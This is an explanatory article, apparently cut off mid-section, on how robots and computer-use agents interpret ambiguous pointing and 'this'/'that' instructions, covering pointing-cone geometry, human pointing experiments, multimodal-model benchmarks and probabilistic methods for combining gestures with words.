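# How AI agents should resolve ambiguous pointing and gestural instructions

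## What a pointing gesture leaves undecided

People often give each other instructions by pointing and saying a few words, such as "move that" or "put it over there", and they now instruct machines the same way. A user points out a box to a robot, circles a face in a photograph for an editing program, or rests the cursor on a paragraph and tells a computer-use agent (an AI system that operates software by reading the screen, clicking and typing) to shorten "this". The agent needs the gesture to make sense of the words, but the gesture alone rarely settles what the user means. The agent has to work out what the user wants and decide whether it is sure enough to act without asking.

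Linguists call this way of referring deixis, a Greek term that the textbook chapter *Deixis and distance* explains as pointing by means of language. The target is the object, region or place the user means, and a candidate is anything in the scene that could be the target. A demonstrative is a word such as "this", "that" or "there", whose target depends on the situation. A reading is one complete interpretation of an instruction, including the target, how much of it the user means, and what to do with it. Gestures include drawn circles, cursor positions and selections as well as hand movements, because these also indicate something without naming it. According to the same chapter, the more two speakers have in common, the less language they need to identify familiar things. A machine usually has much less in common with its user than a colleague would, yet users give it the same short instructions.

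### Put-that-there

The first well-known machine to combine speech with pointing came from MIT's Architecture Machine Group. In *Put-That-There*, Bolt (1980) described a user sitting in an office-sized room, about eight feet from a wall-sized screen, with a small magnetic position sensor on the wrist. The system recognised spoken commands from an active vocabulary of at most 120 words and showed where the user was pointing with a white "x" on the screen. The user could create circles, squares and diamonds, then move, copy, resize, recolour, name or delete them. In *What happened to.. Put-That-There*, Arendsen recalled that everyone working on such interfaces in the late 1990s seemed to pay tribute to Bolt's system.

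The system read the position of the "x" at the instant the user said "there" or "that", so the word acted as what Bolt called a "voice button". A user could say "create a blue square", take a while to find a good spot, and finish with "there". In "put that there", the user points with one arm to both an object and a place, and the system can distinguish them only by when the user says each word.

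When a command left something out, the system used a default the programmers had chosen. A square was medium-sized unless the user gave a size. An item moved "to the right of the green square" landed at a reasonable distance, and the user could adjust it afterwards. As feedback, an item lost some of its colour as soon as the user addressed it, and people naming an item tended to pause until they saw this happen. Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, in *Put-that-there*, went further by using speech output to ask the user about ambiguous input. They assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate.

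That room lacked much of what makes pointing hard. The system acted only on spoken commands, so a stray arm movement did nothing. The screen held a few separate shapes, none of which stood for anything else, and the verbs came from a short list. Bolt remarked that in this simple graphics world, an object's identity amounts to its location. That is not true in a kitchen or a spreadsheet, where a gesture can leave at least six questions open.

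### Six open questions

A gesture can leave undecided whether the user gave an instruction at all. People move their hands while they talk, and a cursor always rests somewhere. In *Toward Open-World Human-Robot Interaction*, Higger, Rygina and colleagues (2023) studied people teaching each other to build with blocks. Before counting gestures, they had to set aside those that only kept time with speech or had nothing to do with the task. An agent has to do that sorting in real time. Missing a pointing gesture can be worse than mistaking an idle movement for an instruction. *A Here-Now Theory of Indexicality* gives the example of someone directing traffic in a parking garage who points to the next space along and yells "put it here". A driver who hears the words but misses the gesture will aim for the spot where the speaker is standing.

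A pointing gesture can also leave undecided which object the user means. A finger aimed at a shelf of jars may fit three of them. The same gesture would be clear if the shelf held one jar, so precision depends on both the gesture and the scene. Higger and colleagues account for both by defining a pointing gesture as precise when only one object relevant to the task lies entirely within the cone that extends from the hand.

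Even when the agent has found the right spot, it may not know how much the user means. Someone who touches a printed page and says "delete this" could mean a word, a line or the whole page. In *From a Logical Point of View*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1953) discusses this difficulty for ostension, the act of defining or naming something by pointing at it. His example is pointing at a river, the Caÿster. The finger points only at a momentary stage of the river. That stage is part of the river, of a particular body of water now flowing downstream, and of any number of less natural collections, so the gesture could indicate any of them.

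Quine gives two remedies. The speaker can add a noun, as in "this river", which picks out the whole river to which the momentary stage belongs, as long as the listener already understands "river". Or the speaker can point again, two days later and at places up and down stream, and say each time that this is the Caÿster. Each new pointing rules out some of the alternatives, and the listener guesses the rest by induction, helped by a tendency to favour the most natural groupings. In an editing program, the first remedy takes one extra word ("delete this line"). The second is too slow for most instructions, though an agent that remembers earlier corrections gets some of its benefit. An agent also needs some equivalent of the listener's tendency to favour natural groupings before it can interpret a touch on a page, because nobody who says "delete this" means the last two letters of one word and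 the first three of the next.

A gesture can also leave open whether the user means this item or this kind of item. Nunberg (1993), in *Indexicality and Deixis*, imagines a shopkeeper who points at two sample plates in turn, the first close by and the second across the room, and says, "These are over at the warehouse, but those I have in stock here." Both samples are in the shop, so the shopkeeper must be talking about the stock of each kind. A warehouse robot that hears "bring me two of those" has to make the same distinction. If it fetches the display plates, it has correctly identified what the user pointed at but not what the user wanted.

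The plates are an example of what philosophers call deferred reference, in which a speaker points at one thing and means another that corresponds to it. In Nunberg's example, a speaker points at a newspaper and says "Murdoch bought that for $10 million", meaning the company that publishes it. Nunberg says this works only if both people know how the two things are related, and if that relation is a useful way to tell the intended thing from others the speaker might have meant. The same remark usually fails with a book because most books, unlike newspapers, do not identify their publishers well.

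Nunberg also shows that the choice between "these" and "those" depends on the thing pointed at, which is why the shopkeeper says "these" about stock that is miles away. The noun, gender and number depend on the thing meant. Someone who points at a book to identify its author says "that writer", and someone who points at a girl and says "he is in real estate" is talking about her father. So when the noun does not fit the object pointed at, the agent has some evidence that the user means something else, and should not immediately assume that its camera or speech recogniser made a mistake.

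Philosophers had mostly treated deferred reference, in which a speaker points at one thing to refer to another, as marginal. Nunberg argued that no coherent account of demonstratives could leave it out, and Borg (2002), in *Pointing at Jack, Talking about Jill*, argued that a theory of meaning must treat deferred uses as semantically identical to ordinary ones. Whatever the right theory is, designers of computer-use agents cannot treat deferred reference as rare. An icon stands for a file and a link stands for a page, so a user who points at either and says "send her that" almost never means the picture on the screen.

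Finally, a pointing gesture leaves open what to do with the target. "Fix this" doesn't specify a change. Bolt's system gave every verb a fixed meaning, but that meaning might not match the user's. For "make that like that", one of the extensions Bolt proposed, the system would replace the first item with a copy of the second. A user who only wanted a yellow circle to turn blue, like the diamond next to it, would lose the circle.

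### A hand, a mark and a cursor

The number of these questions left open depends on the setting, and pointing by hand in a room leaves the most. The agent gets a rough direction and has to infer the target, usually by projecting a pointing cone, a cone-shaped region around that direction that probably contains the target. The cone widens with distance. If it spreads 5° to each side, its radius is about 9 cm one metre from the hand and about 26 cm at three metres, which is wide enough to include several cups.

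People's gestures often do not single out one object. Higger and colleagues classified 1,067 gestures from twelve videos of an instructor teaching a learner to assemble buildings from blocks, some of which were out of sight elsewhere in the room. Only 36.6% of the gestures singled out one object. Another 40.6% indicated a small region, either because the instructor meant the whole group of blocks there or because the instructor meant one block but wasn't sure which. In 9.7%, the instructor pointed vaguely away to convey that the block was somewhere else, and in 11.8%, the instructor mimed the block's shape. Miming, which a cone cannot help interpret, was the most common way to refer to a block that was out of view.

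These shares are rough. On a trial portion of the material, agreement between coders was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a single coder then did the rest. The camera angle also made it hard to tell precise pointing from pointing at a small region. The task called for one block at a time, which probably reduced the number of wide sweeps (1.2%). Still, most robotics research on gesture has assumed that precise pointing makes up nearly all of what people do, and the coding would have to be very wrong for that to be true.

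People tend to use few words when they point. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *YouRefIt*, collected 4,195 clips of people referring to household objects for an imagined viewer behind the camera, and the sentences averaged 3.73 words. The researchers contrast this with averages of 8.43 and 14.40 words in two collections of purely verbal descriptions and conclude that people who can point say less. They may be right, but their comparison table also lists three purely verbal collections with averages of about 3.6 words, so sentence length is weak evidence for this. It may be more telling that the researchers told participants to make each reference unambiguous and still had them walk over and tap the object afterwards, so that annotators could be certain which one it was.

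A mark on a picture or document, such as a circle, an arrow or a stroke, removes the problem of direction because the agent knows exactly which points the pen touched. The mark also stays in place, so the agent and user can both look at it again. Its meaning is less clear. A circle may refer to everything inside it or only the main thing inside it, and the user may have cut off a corner of the target by accident. Bolt suggested the command "delete everything to the left of this", spoken while the user draws a vertical line down the screen. The line marks the edge of the target but isn't part of it, and it is unclear whether the agent should delete a shape that straddles the line.

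A cursor or a selection on a screen is the most exact of the three. The software has the cursor's position to the pixel, and often a list of the elements there; a text selection has a first and a last character. The remaining doubt is mostly about how much the user means and whether the item under the cursor or selection stands for something else. One pixel can belong to a digit, a cell, a row, a table and a file. Because the cursor never leaves the screen, its position is also poor evidence that the user is pointing. A highlighted sentence may be the target, or it may be left over from something the user copied earlier. Bolt's voice button addressed the cursor problem by reading the position only when the user said the word, and this method still helps where people speak to their software. It helps less with typed instructions, since a user may move the mouse out of the way before typing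 "this".

### Two cups

Suppose a user points towards a table with two identical cups on it and tells a household robot, "take that away." One cup is 5° off the robot's estimate of the pointing direction, and the other is 15° off. The first cup is the better guess, but how much better depends on how far people's pointing usually strays from its target.

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the candidates, which sum to one. Suppose it gives 0.7 to the 5° cup and 0.3 to the 15° cup. These probabilities cover only which cup the user means. The user might also want the saucer and spoon gone, or both cups, and "away" could mean the sink or the bin. If the robot is 90% sure that the user means a cup without its saucer and 80% sure about the sink, and the three judgments are independent, its most likely complete interpretation has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about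 0.50. An agent that considers only its confidence in the target will overestimate its chance of doing what the user wanted.

An agent's confidence estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the interpretations it holds with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A calibrated robot can still be unsure most of the time. A robot that reports 95% confidence but is right in only 70% of cases will repeatedly take the wrong cup without seeing any reason to check.

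The robot could check by asking. A clarifying question is one whose answer should change the agent's belief about what the user means. "The one on the left?" does this, while "The white one?" does not, because the cups are identical and the answer would be yes for both. Suppose the 5° cup is on the left, and the user says yes 95% of the time if it is the right cup and 5% of the time if it is not, through mishearing or haste. After a yes, the robot multiplies each cup's old probability by the chance of a yes if that cup is the one the user means, which gives 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 for the left cup and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for the other. Rescaling these to sum to one raises its belief in the left cup from 0.70 to about 0.98.

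To decide whether that gain is worth an interruption, the robot has to choose an action without knowing everything that matters. The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Here the hidden state is the cup the user means. The robot can take one cup, take the other, or ask, and each action has a reward, positive or negative, that depends on the hidden state. The robot can't see that state directly, so it updates its belief after each observation, such as the gesture or an answer from the user, as in the sum above. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so the belief is all the robot needs to carry forward. A planner then compares the expected result of acting now with that of asking first and acting on the answer. The ask threshold is the confidence below which asking has the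 better expected result. It is higher for a robot that would throw the cup in the bin than for one that would put it in the sink.

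## Finding the target of a pointing hand

To find out what a hand is pointing at, an agent usually starts by drawing a line through two points on the user's body, commonly the eye and fingertip, the shoulder and wrist, or the elbow and wrist. Pose-estimation software locates these points in video, and a depth camera places them in three dimensions. The agent then extends the line beyond the hand and looks for objects near it. Across a room, the choice of points can move the estimated target by more than half a metre.

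### From two joints to a place

The calculation is simplest on a flat surface. Sassali and Pieters (2025), in *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a system that lets a worker pick out bolts on a table for a robot arm. It treats the tabletop as a plane, made up of all points P for which n · P + d = 0. Here n is a vector at right angles to the table, and d fixes where the table is. Points on the line from the shoulder S through the wrist W have the form S + t(W − S), where t is 0 at the shoulder and 1 at the wrist. Putting this into the plane's equation gives the value of t at which the line reaches the table:

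t = −(n · S + d) / (n · (W − S))

Suppose the shoulder is 50 cm above the table, and the wrist is 30 cm above it and 45 cm further forward. The line from the shoulder through the wrist drops 20 cm for every 45 cm forward, so it reaches the table about 112 cm in front of the shoulder. If the software places the wrist 2 cm too high, the line drops only 18 cm over the same distance and reaches the table about 12 cm too far away.

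Sassali and Pieters measured an average error of 3.0 to 3.3 cm for pointing with the right hand and 6.4 to 6.7 cm with the left. A single right-handed person did all the pointing, so other users may get quite different results. The table was close to the hand, and errors were still larger for the far targets than for the near ones.

Across a room, error is easier to work with as an angle. The angular error is the angle between the direction the agent infers from the gesture and the true direction of the target. The size of the miss is the distance to the target times the tangent of that angle. At three metres, an angular error of 3° puts the inferred line about 16 cm from the target, and 14.4° puts it about 77 cm away. These figures apply to a target on a surface facing the user, such as a shelf. The miss can be much larger on the floor, because the line meets it at a shallow angle. If the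 hand is 1.2 m up and the user means a spot on the floor three metres away, a line that is 3° too high lands about half a metre too far.

Since any single line will miss by some amount, researchers often replace it with a pointing cone. The line becomes the cone's axis, and the opening angle should reflect how far pointing typically strays. *Measuring and Reconstructing Pointing in Visual Contexts* (Kranstedt, Lücking and colleagues, 2006) reports an early experiment that collected data on the cone's geometry. If the axis is always off in the same direction, it is better to move the axis than to widen the cone.

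### The pointer's line and the observer's line

People make a consistent error of this kind when they watch each other point. Herbort and Kunde (2015), in *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, had 64 students both interpret pointing gestures and make them. As observers, the students saw a computer-generated man from the side, standing one, two or three metres from a vertical pole, and clicked where he seemed to be pointing. The researchers varied the tilt of his arm and head separately, from 20° below horizontal to 20° above. As pointers, they wore motion sensors and pointed at numbered squares on a real pole.

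When the students pointed, they placed the fingertip on the line from the eye to the target. This rule accounted for 97.7% of the variation in target height, compared with 54.9% for a line from the shoulder through the finger. When they watched the man point, they extended the line of his arm instead (91.0%, compared with 39.6% for the eye–finger line). Tilting his arm by 10° moved their answers by 35.3 cm at three metres, while tilting his head by 10° moved them by only 0.6 cm. In a follow-up, six observers could tell where he was looking when his arms hung at his sides, so the head cue was visible, but observers didn't use it when he pointed.

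The line from the eye through the fingertip and the line from the shoulder through the fingertip cross at the fingertip and get farther apart beyond it. If the eye is 25 cm above the shoulder and the fingertip is 70 cm in front of the body, the shoulder line passes 25 × (D − 70) / 70 cm above a target on the eye line at a distance of D cm. That is about 11 cm at one metre and 82 cm at three metres.

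Observers do not go quite that far wrong, because they don't extend the line straight. For each 10° of arm tilt, a straight extension would have moved their answers by about 18, 36 and 55 cm at the three distances. The actual shifts were 16.4, 27.0 and 35.3 cm. Herbort and Kunde explain this with a Bayesian model, in which the observer averages the extended line with a prior guess that targets tend to be at shoulder height:

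estimate = [(1 − w) · y_line / d² + w · y_shoulder] / [(1 − w) / d² + w]

Here y_line is the height at which the arm line reaches the pole, y_shoulder is the height of the pointer's shoulder, and d is the distance in metres. The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the observer relies on the prior guess. Dividing by d² reflects the assumption that extending a line becomes less reliable with distance. The prior guess had a weight of about 0.06 at one metre and 0.35 at three metres. For a target at shoulder height, the three-metre weight would reduce the 82 cm error in the example to about 53 cm.

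Herbort and Kunde then tried the task with six pairs of real pointers and observers. The observers guessed too high at every distance, and the error grew as the pole got further away. Combining the eye–finger rule for pointing with the arm rule for watching predicted their answers well.

Explaining to observers how people point only partly reduces their errors. In *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures?*, Herbort and Kunde (2016) told twelve observers that pointers put the finger between the eye and the target, and that the arm is often misleading. Their errors were only about 25% smaller than those of uninstructed observers. Afterwards, seven of the twelve mentioned the eye–finger line when describing how they had done the task. Those seven were off by 11.6 cm on average, while the other five were off by 20.6 cm, no better than uninstructed observers. This comparison is small and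 was made after the fact, but it suggests that the arm is hard to ignore.

In a second experiment with 18 pairs, the error fell by almost half when pointers closed their eyes before raising their arm. This is consistent with people normally guiding the fingertip by sight. Asking pointers to imagine holding a stick that reached the target had no reliable effect.

Robots have no lifelong habit of following the line of an arm, so designers can give them the pointer's rule from the start, as Herbort and Kunde recommended in 2015. The same concern applies to training data, although they did not discuss it. If annotators label targets by watching from the side as people point, their labels will tend to be too high, and a model trained on them will learn the error. Chen and colleagues avoided this in YouRefIt by having participants tap the object after pointing at it.

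### Where the observer sits

Some experiments have found much smaller errors. In *Accuracy in Detecting Referents of Pointing Gestures Unaccompanied by Language*, Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006) sat pairs of students side by side, with the backs of their chairs 168 cm from a wall that held a line of 70 small numbered boxes. One student pointed at a box and the other wrote down its number. The guesses had an average bias of 3.5° when the line was horizontal and 2.5° when it was vertical. On the vertical line, they were about 6 cm too high. In a third experiment, where a researcher pointed, the biases were 2.5° and 1.8°. Hiding the pointer's body and upper arm behind a board didn't make the guesses worse.

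An earlier study concluded that people need about 15° between targets to tell them apart. Bangerter and Oppenheimer think this result came from using only six targets, since an observer who is guessing has fewer ways to be wrong at the ends of a short row.

Bias is an average in which misses to one side cancel misses to the other, so an observer who was 10° too far left half the time and 10° too far right the other half would have a bias of zero. The typical miss was therefore probably larger than 3°. Designers can use the bias to decide where to point a cone's axis, but not how wide to make the cone.

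The seating probably explains part of the gap between these results and Herbort and Kunde's. An observer sitting next to the pointer sees the fingertip against nearly the same background as the pointer does. Krause and Herbort (2021) concluded in *The observer's perspective determines which cues are used when interpreting pointing gestures* that viewpoint determines whether people go by the direction of the arm or the position of the finger. Viewpoint seems to affect pointers as well. Herbort and Kunde describe an experiment by Wnuczko and Kennedy in which people who pointed while watching themselves in a mirror tended to line up the arm with the target.

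It is less clear how much the viewpoint matters. When Herbort and Kunde showed people the same computer-generated gestures from the side and from over the pointer's shoulder, the average answer changed by only about 3 cm, and the arm rule still fitted well. Artificial figures are probably not the main reason for such differences, because *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space* reports that repeating a virtual-reality experiment with a real human pointer gave a very similar pattern.

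Smart glasses are fairly well suited to finding the target, because the camera is close to the user's eye and the fingertip should appear almost on top of the target. The alignment is not exact because the camera sits a few centimetres to one side of the eye. With the camera 4 cm from the eye and the fingertip 60 cm away, the finger appears about 3° from a target three metres away, which is enough to put it over the wrong jar on a crowded shelf.

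Users may also think their gestures are clearer than they are. In *Subjective Uncertainty in Pointing*, Krause had people point at one shape among 179 similar ones on a large screen, and tracked their eyes. Krause assumed that pointers look over the area they believe the gesture covers. The area they looked over was smaller than the one containing the observers' answers, and the two had different centres. The study appears to have been published only as a conference abstract, which doesn't give the size of the difference. Where people look is also an indirect measure of how sure they are.

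In *Do pointers' choices of finger-referent distances reflect their representations of pointing accuracy?*, Herbort and Krause let people walk up to a map before pointing at a city on it. People went closer when the cities were more crowded together, and they went much closer than a pointing cone would require. So people may compensate for imprecise pointing when moving is easy. Someone giving instructions from a sofa probably won't get up, so an agent shouldn't assume that a confident gesture is precise.

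### Five ways to draw the line

*LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) compared five ways of estimating pointing direction on the YouRefIt recordings. The pose-estimation software found a person in 92.6% of cases, and the results cover only those. Four methods draw a line from one point on the body to the wrist. The fifth centers a cone on the average of the eye-to-wrist, shoulder-to-wrist and elbow-to-wrist lines, and widens it when the three lines differ more in direction.

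| Method | Mean angular error | Equivalent miss at 3 m | Cases in which the cone covered over a quarter of the target's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye to wrist | 24.4° | 136 cm | 71.8% |
| Nose to wrist | 23.2° | 129 cm | 74.6% |
| Elbow to wrist | 20.2° | 110 cm | 77.2% |
| Shoulder to wrist | 17.0° | 92 cm | 86.5% |
| Combined cone | 14.4° | 77 cm | 89.0% |

The combined cone did best on both measures. Angular error is the better guide because the combined cone could open wider than the fixed 15° cone around each of the four single lines, and a wider cone can cover more targets without being aimed more accurately.

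The eye-to-wrist line did worst, which is odd given how closely Herbort and Kunde's pointers followed the eye–finger rule. One reason is that when someone points with a straight arm, the wrist is below the line from the eye to the target. In the earlier example, with a target at shoulder height three metres away and the wrist 18 cm behind the fingertip, the eye-to-wrist line aims about 8° too low, a sizeable error but well short of 24.4°. Much of the rest may come from people pointing casually with a bent arm, or from errors in the estimated pose. When the person faced the camera, He and colleagues also noticed that lines from the eye sometimes diverged from the arm.

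The same example suggests why averaging helps. The shoulder-to-wrist line aims about 19° too high, and so does the elbow-to-wrist line when the arm is straight. Averaging these two with the eye-to-wrist line gives a direction only about 10° too high, because the errors partly cancel. This depends on posture, though. He et al. found that the elbow-to-wrist line was often the most accurate for low targets but tended to overshoot high ones.

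The comparison leaves out the line from the eye to the fingertip, which the psychology experiments favour. He and colleagues used the wrist because software is more likely to lose track of the finer parts of the hand when the hand moves or something blocks the view. An agent should probably use the fingertip when it has a good view of the hand, and the combined cone when it cannot see the fingertip.

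### Multimodal models

A multimodal model, which takes images or video as well as text, can answer questions about a pointing gesture directly from a picture, without explicit geometry. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Bench to test this. It contains 10,567 questions about simulated first-person scenes in which a hand points at something, and 1,162 about real scenes that eight volunteers recorded with smart glasses. The volunteers named each target aloud as they pointed, so the correct answers do not depend on someone else's interpretation of the gesture. The questions cover what the target is, what it does, where it is and what is written on it, and some contain a false premise.

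People scored 95.9% on the test. The best closed models were Gemini 3 Flash at 62.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 62.3%, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 59.3%. Most of the questions were about simulated scenes, where these models did worse. On the real photographs alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0% and people scored 96.0%. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these early 2026 results don't measure what the best systems can do now.

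Even if the scores are out of date, the mistakes show how models misread pointing. Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Most often, the model chose something right next to the finger, or ignored the hand and chose something conspicuous. Less often, it found the right object but made a mistake about it. Both models failed on a photograph in which a user points at a white jacket but the fingertip appears closer to a brown one.

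Mentioning the gesture in the question did not reliably help either. On simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.0% on questions with wording such as "the object I am pointing at" and 59.5% on questions with just "this". The two groups may differ in difficulty, but a model that followed the finger should have handled the explicit wording easily.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, brought large gains. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on simulated pictures. Their simulator puts a virtual hand in front of the camera, turns it until the index finger aims at a chosen object, and discards the picture if something blocks the path between them. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score rose from 58.2% to 77.8%. Its score on real photographs rose from 58.1% to 72.0%, equal to that of Gemini 3 Pro, which was not fine-tuned.

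Some of that improvement probably has little to do with finding what a hand is pointing at. On real photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 53.2% to 88.6% in the category that includes false premises, but only from 47.8% to 60.4% on basic questions about what the target is and looks like. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 69.4% to 95.4% in the false-premise category, but only from 36.5% to 37.5% on the basic questions. LLaVA seems to have learned to recognise false premises without getting any better at finding the target in a real photograph. Qwen3-VL-8B did get better at finding the target, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

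The simulated gestures may be part of the problem. The simulator puts the hand low in the picture and aims the finger itself at the object, whereas people in Herbort and Kunde's study raised the fingertip onto their line of sight. The two gestures look different from the user's viewpoint, and a model trained on one may handle the other badly. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on real pictures to the greater variety of real gestures and surroundings, which could well include this difference. Training on simulated hands that follow the eye–finger rule would be an easy way to test this.

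*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) introduces another benchmark, EgoPoint-Ground, in which models draw a box around the target instead of answering questions about it. It has 15,338 first-person images, of which about 39% are real photographs and the rest are synthetic or edited. At least two objects of the same category appear in 63.7% of the images, so a noun often won't identify the one the user means. The model receives the image, a box showing where the hand is, and a phrase such as "that boy". Its answer counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

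On the real photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B drew a correct box 70.1% of the time, compared with 91.8% for people. The test gave the model the hand's position, which made the task easier than it would be for an agent that has to notice the gesture itself. The researchers raised the score to 81.8% by making Qwen3-VL reason in steps. The model decides which way the hand is pointing, extends an imaginary ray, drops objects far from the ray, and compares the rest with the words. The older geometry can therefore still help inside a newer model, at least for models of that generation.

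### A probability for every candidate

Both benchmarks score a model on a single answer. An agent that is about to move or delete something should output a probability for each candidate, because it should act differently when two candidates are about equally likely than when only one is plausible.

He and colleagues get there from the cone. For a candidate at an angle θ from the axis, the likelihood of the gesture is

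exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where σ is the spread of the pointing errors. The agent calculates this for every candidate and uses it to update its belief, just as the robot did with the user's answer about the cups. In their full system, evidence from the words and the camera enters in the same way.

With those cups at 5° and 15° from the estimated direction, the gesture favours the nearer one by a factor of exp(100 / σ²). If the errors follow a bell curve that is the same in all directions, a mean error of 14.4° corresponds to a σ of about 11.5°, and the nearer cup gets a probability of 0.68. With the 24.4° error of the eye-to-wrist line, it gets 0.57. If a designer used the 3° from the side-by-side experiments as σ, the robot would give the nearer cup a probability of more than 0.9999, but it would be wrong almost a third of the time if its errors really averaged 14.4°.

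A long, steady gesture can produce the same overconfidence. In Sassali and Pieters's tests, readings for each hand varied by only about half a centimetre but were off by 3 to 7 cm on average, so more readings of the same pose would mostly have repeated the error. If the robot treated ten video frames of one held gesture as independent evidence, its probability for the nearer cup would rise from 0.68 to over 0.999.

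The agent should also reserve some probability for "none of these", because the object detector may have missed the target, or the target may be out of view, as some of the blocks were in Higger and colleagues' videos. Otherwise, if the robot has detected only the two cups, their probabilities will sum to one even when the user means the plate behind them. Reserving some probability lets the robot notice when every candidate is a poor fit and look again before it picks up a cup.

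## Combining the gesture with words, gaze and context

Users seldom point without speaking. In *NatSGD* (2024), a collection of commands people gave a robot, about four in five combined speech with a gesture, and only 2.7% were gestures alone. A robot may also be able to tell where the user is looking, and it may know that people clear away empty cups more often than full ones. The agent has to combine these sources of evidence, or channels, into one belief about what the user means.

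### Multiplying the likelihoods

LEGS-POMDP, the system that He and colleagues built, combines its channels by multiplication. For each candidate s, the rule is

belief(s) = k · prior(s) · P(gesture | s)^u · P(words | s)^v · P(image | s)^w

Here prior(s) is the agent's belief before the instruction that s is the target, which can include context such as "people clear away empty cups". The likelihood P(gesture | s) is how probable this gesture would be if s were the target, and P(words | s) and P(image | s) are the corresponding likelihoods for the words and the camera image. The exponents u, v and w are weights. A weight of 1 leaves a channel's likelihood unchanged, a weight of 0 ignores the channel, and values in between reduce its influence. The constant k makes the beliefs sum to one.

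In the example of the two cups, the left cup is 5° from the estimated pointing direction and the right cup is 15° away. Suppose the spread of pointing errors is 10°, and the robot has no prior preference. The gesture likelihoods are exp(−25/200) = 0.88 for the left cup and exp(−225/200) = 0.32 for the right one. Dividing each by their sum gives beliefs of about 0.73 and 0.27.

Now suppose the user said "take that empty cup away", and the right cup looks empty while the left one seems to have some tea in it. If the words fit the right cup four times better than the left, the robot multiplies the right cup's 0.27 by four and rescales, which gives probabilities of about 0.40 for the left cup and 0.60 for the right. The words reverse the ranking, but they also lower the probability of the best guess from 0.73 to 0.60. A robot that kept only its best guess would switch cups without registering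 this drop in confidence.

The weights can change which cup the agent chooses, so a designer who sets them by intuition sometimes determines the result. With a weight of 0.5 on the words, the factor of four becomes a factor of two, and the left cup stays ahead by 0.58 to 0.42. The two cups tie at a weight of about 0.72.

He and colleagues calculate the likelihood of the words from a match score between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a low likelihood, such as 0.2, a score of 1 gives a high one, such as 0.8, and other scores give values in between. With these values, a perfect match counts four times as much as a complete mismatch, as in the example. The low value has to be above zero. Otherwise, one misheard word could permanently rule out the right cup, because later evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

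Multiplication already gives more influence to a more precise channel. If the spread of pointing errors were 5° instead of 10°, the gesture would favour the left cup by about 55 to 1, and the same words would lower the left cup's probability only to 0.93. People behave similarly when they combine sight and touch. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews research in which people rely more on touch when an experimenter makes the visual information noisier.

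Some systems add scores instead. The system in *Resolving Ambiguity in Pointing Gestures Using Contextual Reasoning from Large Language Models* (Yeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave each object one score for the pointing and another for the words, then chose the object with the highest total. In a cluttered room with 19 objects, including pairs of laptops, phones and headphones, it found the target 12.9% of the time from pointing alone, 20.6% from words alone and 32.8% from both. A random choice would be right about 5% of the time.

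The two rules, addition and multiplication, can pick different objects. Suppose the gesture gives a phone 0.60 and a laptop 0.01, while the words give the phone 0.10 and the laptop 0.90. Addition picks the laptop, by 0.91 to 0.70, but multiplication picks the phone, by 0.060 to 0.009. Multiplication suits an agent that assumes both channels are about the same thing, which is usually fair when someone points and speaks at once. If the agent suspects that one channel has nothing to do with the target, addition is more suitable.

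### Real scenes and common sense

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) provides the best test of multiplication on real scenes. Lu, Xiao and Hsu collected 100 instructions with pointing gestures, at distances of up to three metres. Their system uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a multimodal model, to list the objects or places that fit the words and the scene, with a confidence score for each. It then multiplies each score by a likelihood calculated from the positions of the user's eye and fingertip. The system found the target 83% of the time, compared with 51% without the model's scores and 46% without the eye-and-fingertip likelihood.

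Accuracy fell to 58% when the researchers switched to a Gaussian likelihood with a spread of one radian, or about 57°. With so wide a spread, the gesture would favour the left cup over the right one by only about 3%, so the robot would nearly ignore it.

In one demonstration, a robot was holding a cup and the user pointed to where it should go. The pointing geometry alone gave substantial probability to the floor and to spots near a bin. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a higher score to putting the cup on a table, and multiplying the two picked out the left side of the table. Context should help in this way, but the same preference would work against someone who wanted the cup on the floor. The risk is greater because nobody has calibrated the model's confidence scores. Lu and colleagues treat them as relative preferences, since calibration would take a very large set of examples. Giving these scores a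 weight below 1 would be a sensible precaution.

Some multimodal models make little use of gesture when given the words and the video together, at least without further training. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL a grid of 16 objects and asked which one a speaker was referring to, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The smaller of two versions was right 12.85% of the time from the transcript, 6.12% from video of the gesture and 12.80% from both. The larger version scored 19.12% from the transcript and 19.10% from both. The gestures came from conversations over video, so they probably included miming as well as pointing.

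Xie and Alanwar found a similar bias towards text in a task without gestures. They showed six multimodal models a marker on a ruled line, along with a sentence that gave a slightly different position. They varied how blurred the marker was and how exact the sentence was. All six models relied more on the image when it was the more reliable source, but the adjustment was only 11% to 82% as large as it should have been. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence. If the same bias applies to pointing, models will often follow the words when a user points at one cup and describes another.

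Adding gestures to the training data may not fix this. Xie and Alanwar also trained a robot-control model on images with a coloured square in the corner, whose colour always identified the task. The instruction identified the task too, and the model never learned to use the square. By analogy, a model may learn little from gestures that only repeat the words, so its training data should include many cases like "take that", where only the gesture shows which object is meant.

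### What "this" and "that" add

A pointing gesture gives a direction but little information about distance. If one cup stands behind another along the same line, the gesture fits both. A demonstrative such as "this" or "that" can help because it often indicates how far away the target is.

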